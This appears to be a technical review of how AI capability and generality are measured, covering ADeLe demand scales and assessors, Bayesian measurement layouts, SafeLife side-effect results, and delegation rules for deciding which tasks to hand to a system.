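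In twelve of the thirteen analyses, the correlation was between −0.32 and 0.32, so a subject's capability was a poor guide to its generality. The exception was object recognition, at 0.92. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that the experiment's design may have caused this high correlation, because it covered only a small range of difficulties and pooled the answers of whole groups.

The letter series gives the clearest example of high capability without high generality. Two of the programs looked for arithmetic progressions. Both had high capability, between 11 and 12, because they solved some difficult series of that type. But they failed simple series that followed other patterns, and their generality was lower than that of most of the people. Someone who saw only the difficult series they solved would have badly overestimated how they would do on the easy ones.

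Machines can be more general than people. In a separate set of simple trial-and-error exercises, basic learning programs had about the same capability as people but higher generality.

Spearman's law of diminishing returns, an old idea in psychology, holds that general intelligence shows up less strongly in more able groups. If something similar were true of AI, developers might have to give up generality as they increased capability. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found no sign of this pattern in most of their data. Among the 48 people who completed letter series, the more capable ones tended to be more general (a correlation of 0.36).

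This evidence is enough to show that capability and generality don't always rise together. It is much weaker on how often this happens, because several of the groups were tiny and the tests were narrow. None of the machines was a large language model, so the correlations can't be applied to today's leading systems.

### Control and risk in a grid world

Burden and Hernández-Orallo wanted to connect measures like these to safety, and added a third quantity that they call *control*. They define everything in an imaginary grid of squares. An agent starts on one square and has a fixed number of moves to reach a goal, moving up, down, left or right. Some squares may be pits, and an agent that enters a pit can't leave it. The main measures are:

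- *Difficulty*: 1 minus the probability that an agent moving at random reaches the goal in time.
- *Control*: how regular the agent's movements are. The calculation starts from the entropy of the squares the agent is likely to visit, which is high when its visits are scattered and hard to predict. Control is the maximum possible entropy minus this figure, averaged over the grids where the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ. The researcher picks the acceptable failure rate δ in advance.
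- *Risk*: the probability that the agent falls into a pit, averaged over all grids.

Capability is again the area under the curve, and generality is roughly how steeply the curve drops. An agent that succeeds only when the goal is nearby is general but not very capable. One that succeeds only when the goal is in the upper half of the grid is a specialist, perhaps because the goal was usually there in its training grids.

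"Control" here means how regular an agent's behavior is, not whether people can direct it or switch it off. An agent that nobody could stop would still have high control if its behavior were regular.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo claim that more control leads to less risk. They reason that if control goes up, the agent's movements must be less scattered on the grids where it is likely to succeed, so it makes fewer moves off the successful path and has fewer chances to fall into a pit. They report no experiment to test this argument.

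The argument has a serious gap because the control measure leaves out the grids where most of the danger is likely to be. It includes only grids where the chance of success is at least 1 − δ. An agent in a pit can't reach the goal, so the chance of falling into a pit on those grids is at most δ. If δ is 5%, extra control can reduce the risk there by at most five percentage points.

Suppose an agent has learned to move straight right. On half the grids, the goal is to the right and the way is clear. On the other half, there is a pit in the way. The agent always succeeds on the clear grids and its movements there are perfectly regular, so its control is very high, but its risk is 50%.

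The claim can fail even on the grids where success is likely. One agent might alternate at random between two safe routes, while another always takes a single route but falls into a pit beside it 4% of the time. The first agent visits more squares and so has lower control, but it never falls.

It still seems right that regular behavior makes a system easier to predict, and that predictable behavior is safer when it is also good. Burden and Hernández-Orallo attach this condition in their general discussion of control, where they say that deliberate actions do not guarantee safety if the system's goals are bad. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists consistency separately from safety. Consistency includes whether repeated runs follow a similar path, while safety depends on how often a system breaks its constraints and how bad the consequences are.

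*Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, a follow-up study by Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, did run experiments, though on side effects instead of pits. It used SafeLife, a test environment in which patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules. Each agent had to build patterns on marked squares and then reach an exit. The board also contained green cells that the agent was supposed to leave alone, but its training neither rewarded nor punished disturbing them. The side-effect score ran from 0 for an agent that left the green cells alone to 1 for an agent that destroyed them all.

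| Agent | Tasks passed | Average side-effect score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moves at random | 10% | 0.69 |
| DQN (a learning method), 5 million training steps | 4% | 0.23 |
| DQN, 30 million steps | 30% | 0.25 |
| PPO (another learning method), 5 million steps | 68% | 0.32 |
| PPO, 30 million steps | 71% | 0.24 |

The trained agents' pass rates differed greatly, but their side-effect scores were fairly close together and varied a lot from one episode to the next. More capable agents were not reliably safer. The DQN agent with the least training had the lowest side-effect score, probably in part because it explored so little of the board.

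PPO agents did more damage when they explored more, which fits the idea that agents that wander more are more dangerous. However, exploration is not the same as entropy, and boards with fewer green cells were also easier to explore, so the design of the boards explains some of the pattern. PPO agents did the most damage on tasks where they earned a moderate reward, which Burden and colleagues suspect were tasks they only partly knew how to do.

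That suggests a practical safeguard, which is to make agents switch to a safe policy whenever their confidence falls below a set threshold. Burden, Hernandez-Orallo and Heigeartaigh (2022) later tested this in *How Sure to Be Safe?* and found that it made better combinations of performance and safety possible.

### How much depends on the difficulty scale

Changing the difficulty scale can change these figures. If a researcher relabels the tasks in the earlier example by squaring each difficulty and dividing by 10, the scale still runs from 0 to 10 and the tasks stay in the same order, but a task at 5 moves to 2.5. Cutoff's capability drops from 5 to 2.5, while Half-and-half's stays at 5. Half-and-half now appears twice as capable as Cutoff, although neither system's answers have changed. Cutoff's generality is still unlimited, because the tasks keep their order and its results still form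 a perfect step.

The grid world has a similar oddity. Burden and Hernández-Orallo define difficulty by how often an agent that moves at random fails, so at difficulty h this agent succeeds with probability 1 − h. If the grids cover the whole scale, its curve is a straight line from 1 down to 0, and its capability is 0.5 out of a possible 1, even though it has no skill and they expect its capability to be low.

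Changing the order of the tasks has a larger effect. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used two difficulty scales to compare 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species by petal and sepal size. The first scale rated a flower as difficult if many of the ten most similar flowers belonged to other species, and the second if a decision tree needed many questions to classify it.

| | Scale based on similar flowers | Scale based on number of questions |
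| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation of generality with capability | −0.32 | 0.11 |
| Most capable program | A neural network | A linear discriminant |
| Most general program | A decision tree combined with naive Bayes | A support vector machine |

Both analyses used the same flowers and programs, but a developer looking for the most general program, or the most capable one, would have picked a different program depending on the scale.

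Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer difficulty scales based on the task itself. If difficulty depends on how other systems perform, adding many copies of one unusual system to the comparison changes which tasks count as hard. They also recommend including tasks so easy that every system solves them and tasks so hard that none does, because without them the top or bottom of the curve is missing.

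A difficulty scale based on the task may not match what makes the task hard for the system. In the smell experiment, difficulty was the number of odours a rat had to remember, up to about 70. For most of the rats, success rates hardly depended on this number, so their generality was low. The rats may have been erratic, or the number of odours may not be what makes the task hard for a rat. On a scale that better matched the rats' difficulties, the same data might have shown a much sharper drop in success, and therefore much higher generality.

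## Inferring a capability profile and predicting new results

Changing the difficulty scale was enough to change which flower-sorting program looked most capable. Zhou and colleagues addressed this kind of problem by defining their scales in writing before they ran their experiments. Their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), has 18 scales on which researchers can place a new text question without knowing how any system performed on it. The preprint appeared in March 2025. *Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

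ADeLe gives each system a capability profile and can also predict whether the system will answer a particular new question correctly. The best predictions don't come from the profile, so the profile and the predictions need separate evidence.

### The 18 scales

Zhou and colleagues started with a list of abilities from research on people, animals and machines. Earlier researchers had used the list only to mark whether a task needed an ability. Zhou and colleagues kept the abilities that apply to written questions, split some of them, turned them into scales, and added scales for knowledge and for things that make a question harder without requiring more ability.

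| Group | Scales |
| --- | --- |
| Cognitive abilities (11) | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one does and doesn't know; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences (including medicine and law); formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
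| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality (how unlikely the question is to have appeared online or in textbooks); volume (how long a competent person would need) |

Atypicality is included because a system may have memorised a common question. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess will fail. It is 75 for a multiple-choice question with four options.

Each of the 18 scales has a rubric that describes every level from 0 to 5+ and gives three example questions per level. To make the levels comparable across scales, Zhou and colleagues used the rule of thumb that roughly one person in 10^(*l*−1) should be able to answer a question at level *l*. That means one in ten at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3 and one in ten thousand at level 5. For the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle, high school, undergraduate and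 graduate education.

The rule of thumb depends on the judgment of whoever wrote the rubrics. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to improve on it by having a language model estimate the share of the world's population that would answer each question correctly. The estimate accounts for schooling, forgetting, age, health and language, and the researchers convert the share to a difficulty on a logarithmic scale. This makes the link to people explicit, but the adjustment is still a language model's estimate.

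Zhou and colleagues also want the scales to support ratios, so that level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2. They interpret doubling the demand as halving the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). That doesn't match the curves they fit. On a logistic curve, the log-odds fall by the same amount at every level, for example from 3 at level 1 to 2 at level 2 and 0 at level 4. Reading the levels as roughly equal steps is safer than saying that one task is twice as demanding as another.

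### How a language model rates the questions

People took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale using the rubrics, so Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, instead. For each question and scale, they gave the model the question and the scale's rubric and told it to reason step by step before choosing a whole number from 0 to 5. This produced 289,944 ratings across 16,108 questions and 18 scales.

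Five of the co-authors checked a sample of 900 questions, 50 for each scale, with three people rating each question. They then met to reach a consensus, discussing any question whose ratings differed by two levels or more and taking a majority vote on the rest.

They measured agreement with the r_WG index. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 is about what random ratings would produce, and researchers usually accept 0.7 or more. Before the meeting, agreement among the people averaged 0.83 and was lowest for knowledge of social sciences, at 0.70. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86 and was lowest for knowledge of applied sciences, at 0.75.

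So GPT-4o matched the consensus about as well as the people had matched each other. But the index can be high even when raters disagree. On a six-level scale, by the usual formula, two raters who were always one level apart would still score about 0.83. Since one level is supposed to mean a tenfold difference in how many people can answer, a single rating is only a rough guide, and the method relies on errors averaging out over thousands of questions. The human raters were members of the project, and outsiders with only the rubrics might agree less.

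### From ratings to a profile

The questions come from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks, mostly published at AI conferences in 2024. They include law school admission, chemistry, medical calculation and olympiad mathematics questions. Zhou and colleagues kept only benchmarks on which GPT-4-level models scored below 75%, and only questions with a definite right answer. About a third of the questions come from one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects.

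To profile a system, researchers take these steps:

1. Run it on all the questions and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Choose a scale, such as logical reasoning. For each level, keep only the questions that require that level of logic and no higher level on any other scale.
3. Plot the success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve through the points.
4. Find the level at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the system's ability on that scale.
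5. Repeat for the other 17 scales.

The second step is there because hardly any question requires just one ability. If a question needs level 2 logic and level 5 chemistry, a wrong answer probably has more to do with the chemistry, so counting it when measuring logic would understate the system's logic ability.

Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural sciences. That estimate uses the 3,785 questions on which no other demand was higher than the demand for this knowledge, and the model got 62% of them right. Adding more level-5 questions would lower that percentage but leave the ability at 4.3.

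The estimate also uses only the one system's results. Many methods from human testing estimate ability using results from a whole population of test-takers. This works for people because their population is fairly stable, but populations of AI models change every few months. Zhou and colleagues cite two studies of the factors underlying language models' scores. One found three factors, while the other, published a few months later with a different set of models, found one.

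Researchers can then compare a profile with the demands of a new task. In the earlier example, the system's abilities were (1, 2, 4, 2) and the task's demands were (0, 4, 1, 0), so the system fell short on the second ability. The comparison also suggests finding a system that is stronger on that ability or redesigning the task to need less of it.

### What the benchmarks turned out to test

Once GPT-4o has rated a benchmark's questions, researchers can see what the benchmark tests without testing any model on it. Zhou and colleagues looked for two faults. A benchmark lacks *specificity* if it requires abilities it isn't supposed to measure. It lacks *sensitivity* if it covers only a narrow range of levels of the ability it is supposed to measure.

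Many tests required abilities they weren't meant to measure, and many covered too narrow a range of difficulty. One set of civil service examination questions is meant to test logical reasoning, but answering them requires considerable ability on almost every scale except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. A system might score badly because of weak logic, weak reading or missing knowledge. Three tests of reasoning about time (TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA) covered too narrow a range of difficulty. However, ADeLe has no scale for reasoning about time, so this criticism of the three tests must rest on related scales such as logic.

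Most of the 20 benchmarks required no modelling of other minds or spatial reasoning. A developer who reported scores on all of them could give an impression of great breadth while having learned little about how the system reasons about people.

### Model size and reasoning training

Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 language models: six from OpenAI, five of Meta's Llama models, and four small models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its much larger R1. The models' overall scores ranged from 10.2% for OpenAI's old Babbage-002 to 84.3% for o1.

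A model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. Logic and quantitative reasoning improved most in "reasoning models", which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. These models were also better at identifying relevant information and at modelling other minds, even when they had only 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The result on modelling other minds surprised Zhou and colleagues, who advise caution because it rests on only about 300 questions.

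An average score can hide these differences. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model got 69.8% of the questions right, and Llama-3.1-405B, which is almost 30 times larger, got 68.3%. Someone choosing by average would treat them as equals, but if they follow the general pattern, the smaller model is better at reasoning and the larger one knows more, so they would suit different jobs.

In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, abilities grew little between the second-largest model and the largest. Overall scores can level off because they can't exceed 100%. An ability scale has no such limit, so this slowdown is better evidence that extra size was bringing smaller gains.

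Some of the apparent effect of reasoning training may come from longer answers or a better starting model. The reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, while the others were limited to 2,000. The small reasoning models also came from a different family from the Llama models, and OpenAI has not disclosed the size of most of its models. Microsoft reports that GPT-5, a newer reasoning model, shows similar gains, including in interpreting what users want.

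### Predicting individual answers

An *assessor* is a separate model that predicts whether a system will succeed on a question. Zhou and colleagues trained one for each of the 15 models. Each assessor takes the question's 18 demand levels and unguessability as inputs and outputs a probability of success. It is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

They compared it with two assessors that work from the wording of the question. One is a random forest that uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the meanings of words. The other is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned (further trained) to make these predictions. Each assessor had three tests:

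- *Familiar tasks*: the researchers split the questions at random into ten parts, trained on nine and predicted the tenth.
- *New tasks*: they left whole tasks out of the training.
- *New benchmarks*: they left whole benchmarks out.

The preprint measures discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well an assessor separates successes from failures. Its score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect assessor scores 1. Calibration is how well predicted probabilities match observed success rates. Its score here is the average gap between them, so lower is better. The averages in the table give more weight to the more accurate models.

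| Test | Measure | Demand levels | Embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar tasks | Discrimination | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| | Calibration error | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| New tasks | Discrimination | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| | Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| New benchmarks | Discrimination | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |
| | Calibration error | 0.037 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

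On familiar tasks, the forest trained on demand levels only matches the fine-tuned model's predictions, although it trains in about four seconds on an ordinary processor and the fine-tuning took 300 hours on a specialised chip. Demand levels have the advantage on new benchmarks, where the assessor that uses embeddings does slightly worse than guessing. That assessor had presumably learned which topics a model was good at in the old benchmarks, and the pattern didn't carry over. A high demand for logic, however, makes a question harder whatever its topic.

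At a discrimination of 0.747, the assessor still ranks a success and a failure in the wrong order about one time in four. The drop was also uneven. Discrimination fell from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, and from 0.853 to 0.710 for o1. The other reasoning models showed drops similar to o1's, which is a concern because most of the leading systems released since then are reasoning models.

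Good calibration can also be misleading. The assessor for o1 had a calibration error of only 0.015 on new benchmarks, but its discrimination there was poor. An assessor that gave every question an 84% chance of being answered correctly would be almost perfectly calibrated for o1 on familiar tasks, but useless for deciding which answers to check. A company needs calibration to estimate how many errors to expect next month and discrimination to find them.

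Microsoft says the method predicts performance on new tasks with "~88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The preprint reports similar figures for these two models, 0.882 and 0.870, but these are discrimination scores on familiar tasks. If Microsoft took its number from these scores, it was wrong to call it "accuracy" and to apply it to new tasks. The preprint's figures for the same models on new benchmarks are 0.826 and 0.818.

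The "new" benchmarks were fairly similar to the old ones, since all 20 consist of written questions whose answers a grader can mark right or wrong. Zhou and colleagues expect a battery that covers more combinations of demands to give better predictions, which is plausible but untested. It is unknown how well the assessor would predict results on a week of office work or a long software project.

### Measurement layouts

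Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, take a more hand-built approach. In their example, an agent in a simulated arena fails to fetch a reward hidden behind one of three walls. It may not understand that hidden objects still exist (object permanence), it may have forgotten which wall to look behind, or it may be bad at getting around walls. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from this failure alone, but they can by also looking at the agent's results on other tasks.

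A *measurement layout* is a diagram that connects the features of each task to the capabilities it requires, with a formula on each connection. The basic formula subtracts the demand from the capability to get a margin, then turns the margin into a probability:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

A margin of zero gives 50%, a margin of 2 gives 88% and a margin of −2 gives 12%.

Burden and colleagues applied this to 68 agents that had entered the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents search an arena for rewards. In their layout, the demand on navigation is the distance to the reward, and a reward directly behind the agent counts as 50% further away. One agent, Juohmaru, had an estimated navigation ability of 2.5, in the same units as distance. If the reward is 1 unit straight ahead, Juohmaru's margin is 1.5 and it has an 82% chance of navigating there. If the reward is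 4 units behind it, the distance counts as 6, so the margin is −3.5 and the chance is 3%.

These calculations predict results from capabilities. To infer capabilities from results, the researchers use Bayesian inference. They start by treating all capability levels as equally plausible, then work out how likely the observed results would be at each level and give more weight to the levels that make those results likely.

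A simplified case shows how this narrows down the cause of a failure. Suppose an agent's navigation and memory are each equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong ability succeeds at its part of a task 90% of the time, and a weak one 20%. Now suppose the agent fails a task that requires both.

| What the tester has seen | Chance that navigation is weak | Chance that memory is weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
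| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| Failure on a task that needs both | 64% | 64% |
| The same failure, then success on a task that needs only navigation | 28% | 74% |

After the failure, poor navigation and poor memory are equally likely explanations. The later success makes poor navigation less likely and poor memory more likely, although the agent has never taken a test of memory alone.

Software does the same for many abilities at once, on continuous scales. It also estimates biases, such as a tendency to turn right, and a noise level for failures that the listed demands don't explain. Each estimate comes with a margin of error, which the published ADeLe profiles lack. With only 69 tasks to learn from, the software put Juohmaru's navigation ability at 2.5 plus or minus 1.1, a wide margin on a scale that goes up to 5.3.

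For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of the tasks, the layout predicted results on tasks held back from the analysis better than the agent's average score did. There was little left to explain for agents that nearly always passed or nearly always failed.

Nobody knows the true abilities of those 68 agents, so Burden and colleagues also ran a blind test. One team invented 30 imaginary agents with known abilities and simulated their results on a set of object permanence tasks. A second team, which had not seen the abilities, tried to work them out from the results. It described about three-quarters of the agents correctly, and it was very good at spotting a single weakness in an otherwise able agent.

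The failures are more instructive for safety. Some of the imaginary agents were "fraudsters" that appeared to have object permanence but only followed a shortcut, such as going to where they last saw the reward. The layout did not detect them. Another agent understood hidden objects only in tasks involving cups. The second team had not included the type of task in its diagram, so the layout wrongly indicated that this agent lacked object permanence and was bad at handling platforms. A layout can only attribute a failure to causes that its designers thought of.

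Designing a layout takes detailed knowledge of the tasks, and each new field needs a new layout. ADeLe's general rubrics remove the need for this work, but they explain failures in broader terms. Researchers could combine the two, for example by using ADeLe's demand levels as inputs to a layout, and Zhou and colleagues suggest something similar.

### Whether a strength can make up for a weakness

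Abilities are *compensatory* when one can stand in for another. Zhou and colleagues give the example of recognising a friend by face or by voice, where sharp hearing makes up for poor eyesight. An ability is a *bottleneck* when the task can't be done without it. Finding a reward in the arena takes both sight and navigation, so navigation skill doesn't help an agent that cannot see. Burden and colleagues add compensatory abilities together and multiply bottlenecks.

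The choice can reverse a forecast. In the example with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and demands (0, 4, 1, 0), the margins are 1, −2, 3 and 2. The basic formula turns these into separate chances of 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%, and there are several ways to combine them:

| Way of combining the four chances | Chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| Multiply them | 7% |
| Take the lowest | 12% |
| Take the geometric mean | 52% |
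| Take the ordinary average | 67% |
| Take the highest | 95% |

The forecast of failure is therefore correct only if the second ability is a bottleneck. Multiplying the chances creates a different problem when there are many abilities, because a system with a 90% chance on each of 18 scales would have a combined chance of only 15%, even if the scales overlap so much that they describe a few underlying difficulties.

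Zhou and colleagues tested three ways of predicting answers from the profile without training an assessor. The discrimination scores were 0.741 for the ordinary average, 0.738 for the geometric mean, and 0.757 for a mean between the two. All three are well below the trained assessor's 0.839 on familiar tasks, and their calibration errors were much worse, at 0.106 or more. People can read the profile, but it predicts less well than the assessor, which learns from the demands directly.

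The three scores are too close together to show how far abilities compensate for one another. The comparison may also have been unfair to the geometric mean, because its formula includes the chance of guessing correctly as one of its terms. For a fully open question that chance is zero, which makes the whole mean zero however able the system is. This could explain why its forecasts were badly calibrated for the strongest models, with an error of 0.312 for o1.

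Until there is better evidence, the cautious assumption depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to rely on a system should assume that its weakest relevant ability limits its overall performance, but someone worried that it could help with an attack should assume that another strength, a tool or a knowledgeable user might make up for that weakness.

### How far to trust the ratings and profiles

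The most obvious objection is that language models helped run a test of language models. GPT-4o rated the demands of every question, screened the questions for wrong answer keys and ambiguity, and graded the answers together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was also one of the 15 models tested, and its assessor had the best discrimination of all. GPT-4o may simply have given high ratings to the questions that were difficult for it.

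Some evidence counts against this. GPT-4o made its ratings from the questions, without seeing any system's answers. Llama-3.1-405B, which a different company built, was almost as predictable. Weak models were harder to predict, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very easy questions. In a manual check of 100 grades, 98 were correct.

The screening is less reassuring. When GPT-4o flagged an answer key as wrong, a human reviewer agreed in 32% of sampled cases and was unsure in 62%. The researchers then dropped a further 12% of questions because the two graders did not clearly agree about GPT-4o's answers. The remaining questions may be cleaner and more predictable than the ones people ask in practice.

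The objection is harder to answer for questions beyond the rater's own ability, because the rater may not recognise how demanding they are. Current systems are much stronger than GPT-4o, and a newer model could replace it as the rater, but the scales might then shift with each change of rater. Checking every new rater against a fixed set of human-rated questions would help to detect this.

The demands are also correlated. Questions that require a lot of abstraction usually require a lot of logic and critical thinking too, and two of the correlations are above 0.8. This matters little for prediction as long as new questions follow the same pattern. A simple way to check how much the scales overlap is to use an assessor with only a few of them. With five demands plus unguessability, Zhou and colleagues' assessor had a discrimination of 0.742 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.747 with the full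 set.

Correlation between the scales is a bigger problem for explanations. If a system fails a question that requires level 5 in both logic and abstraction, the failure counts against it on both scales, and the profile can't show which one caused it. There is similar evidence from another test, in which an assessor given only a question's atypicality, volume and unguessability, and nothing about reasoning or knowledge, still reached 0.742 on familiar tasks. Separating the causes would take questions that are demanding on one scale and easy on the rest, and existing benchmarks contain few of them.

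The scales have too few hard questions at the top. The best models still succeed fairly often at level 5, so the data can't show where their success would fall to half. The published abilities above 5 depend on the shape of the fitted curve and on an assumption that success reaches zero at an imaginary level 20. An ability of 6 for a strong system is therefore closer to an extrapolation than to a measurement. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics that would divide everything now rated 5+ into levels from 5 to 10 and beyond.

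This problem gets worse as models improve. The highest-scoring model in the preprint, a version of o1 from December 2024, already answered 84.3% of the questions correctly. A much stronger system would get nearly everything right, so evaluators could conclude only that its abilities are above the top of the scale. The 15 profiles are now mainly of historical interest, but the method might last if someone keeps adding harder questions.

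Other researchers have started to build on this approach. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used the rubrics, again with a language model as the rater, to measure propensities. Prunty and colleagues applied it to workplace tasks, and a proposal for applying the EU AI Act also adopts it. In the forum post *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a secondary author of the ADeLe paper, who admits to probable bias, argues that scales for propensities could help researchers test whether a system has the aims its developers intended.

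Researchers can use the rubrics without checking them. The project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, invites other researchers to contribute results, rate new benchmarks and add levels or scales. For a convincing replication, people outside the project would need to use a different model to rate new questions, then publish their predictions for a current system before running it.

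## Using a profile to choose which tasks to give a system

A company can decide task by task what to give a system if it has the system's capability profile, or an assessor that estimates the system's chance of success on each task. The system with the best average score isn't always the one the company can safely use for the most work.

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) compares two self-driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. The other performs better overall, but its failures are random. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider the first system safer because a driver can take over from it at dusk, but cannot predict when the second will fail.

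Checking a system's work also takes less work when its failures are predictable, but people can't reliably predict those failures by intuition. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one study in which people were barely better than chance at predicting GPT-4's successes. In another, people who had already used a model overestimated how well it would do next, especially when the model was large and the stakes were high.

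A system that fails every task is perfectly predictable but useless, so the choice of tasks must also take into account how much work the system can do at an acceptable risk. That amount depends on how serious a failure would be.

### The delegation rule

Let *p* be the system's chance of success on a task, *B* the benefit of a success and *H* the harm of a failure, both compared with not giving the system the task. The average gain from handing the task over is:

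p × B − (1 − p) × H

This is positive when:

p > H / (H + B)

So if a failure does as much harm as a success does good, the cut-off is 0.5. If the harm is 19 times the benefit, the cut-off is 19/20, or 0.95. These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the other invented examples below.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) analyses a version of this rule that Chow published in 1970 for programs that sort items into classes and may decline to answer. If the penalty for declining is a fraction *c* of the penalty for an error, the program should answer only when its chance of being right is above 1 − *c*. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, suggest putting the rule into test instructions. The instructions would state a confidence target *t*. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong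 answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 0.95, the penalty is 19 points, as in the example above.

Now suppose an assessor predicts a success rate of 0.96 on 1,000 tasks, just above the cut-off. The result depends on the true rate:

| True success rate | Successes | Failures | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.96 | 960 | 40 | 960 − 40 × 19 = 200 |
| 0.95 | 950 | 50 | 950 − 50 × 19 = 0 |
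| 0.923 | 923 | 77 | 923 − 77 × 19 = −540 |
| 0.90 | 900 | 100 | 900 − 100 × 19 = −1,000 |

If the true rate is 0.90, the company loses 1,000 instead of gaining the 200 it expected, even though it followed the rule correctly. Calibration is therefore a safety property in its own right. The third row shows the result if the prediction were too high by 0.037, the average calibration error of ADeLe's assessors on new benchmarks.

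An assessor can also seem well calibrated on average when its highest predictions are too high. Tasks whose chances of success it overestimates are more likely to clear the cut-off, so the company hands over too many of them. A developer should therefore check calibration among the tasks that the rule would hand over. The exact chance matters much less than which side of the cut-off it falls on. With a cut-off of 0.8, for example, the right decision is the same whether the true chance is 0.88 or 0.96.

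### What the rule says about weak and strong systems

Suppose a law office has 1,000 contracts to summarise, 600 short and 400 long. A system called "Steady" gets 99% of the short ones right but only 20% of the long ones. Another, "Patchy", gets 85% of each kind right, and nobody can tell in advance which ones it will get wrong. The office uses the delegation rule to decide which contracts to hand over, and each good summary is worth 1.

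| | Steady | Patchy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall success rate | 67.4% | 85% |
| Net gain if a bad summary costs 1 | 588 (short contracts only) | 700 (all contracts) |
| Net gain if a bad summary costs 19 | 480 (short contracts only) | 0 (no contracts) |

When mistakes are serious, the office can't use Patchy without checking its work, and handing it everything would lose 2,000. Patchy is the better choice only if a bad summary loses less than about 1.8 times what a good one gains. So a weaker, more predictable system is safer to deploy for high-stakes work, but not for all work.

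The rule also needs adjusting when the alternative is a person who makes mistakes too. Suppose a good summary is worth 10, a bad one costs 90, and using the system saves 3 in wages per contract. If the lawyer who would otherwise do the work is right 98% of the time, the system breaks even at 95%, because its extra mistakes cost an average of 3 per contract, the same amount it saves in wages.

A bigger problem is that some failures do much more harm than others. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes a common pattern among AI agents in which most failures are benign but some are catastrophic. Suppose 99% of failures cost 1 and the other 1% cost about 1,800. The average is still 19, so the cut-off is still 0.95. But if the system's success rate is 0.96, a company that gives it 1,000 tasks has a 67% chance of seeing no catastrophe and gaining about 920. The company might then easily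 conclude that failures cost only about 1 and lower its cut-off to 0.5.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton leave safety out of the overall reliability score and treat it as a separate, hard constraint. They do this because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. Developers take a similar approach to severe misuse and loss of control when they set fixed capability thresholds.

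### Operating regions

An *operating region* is the set of conditions in which people can expect a system to work acceptably. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the idea with six imaginary self-driving cars that each have an average success rate of 62.5%. Car A's results depend on how winding the road is, and car B's on how foggy it is. Cars C and D depend on both in a fairly simple way, while cars E and F show no simple pattern. The owner of car A can keep to straight roads, but the owner of car E has no such rule. How predictable a system seems depends partly on the method and resources people use to predict it, so someone with a better method or more resources might still find a rule for car E.

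*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* formally defines an operating region as a "validity envelope", the largest set of situations in which the system's expected success is high enough and the predictor's error is low enough. The second condition matters because a forecast of success is no use if the predictor is often wrong.

Pacchiardi and colleagues measure the size of this region for a system and its assessor together:

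1. The assessor estimates the chance of success on each task before the system sees it.
2. The researchers reject every task below some cut-off and measure the error rate on the rest.
3. They find the lowest cut-off at which the error rate is within a chosen limit, such as 5%, 10% or 20%.
4. The share of tasks they still accept is the size of the operating region.

In one illustration, to keep errors below 20%, one system must reject 80% of its tasks and another must reject 60%, so the second can do twice as much work. Developers can increase the share of tasks a system can take on by improving the system, improving the assessor that predicts its failures, or training a system whose failures are easier to predict.

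But a limit on the average error rate is weaker than the delegation rule. Suppose a region contains 900 tasks with a 99% success rate and 100 tasks with a 60% success rate. The overall error rate is 4.9%, which is within a 5% limit. If each success is worth 1 and each failure loses 19, the 900 tasks gain 720 in total, but the 100 tasks lose 700, which cancels almost all of that gain. The company should apply the cut-off separately to each kind of task it can identify.

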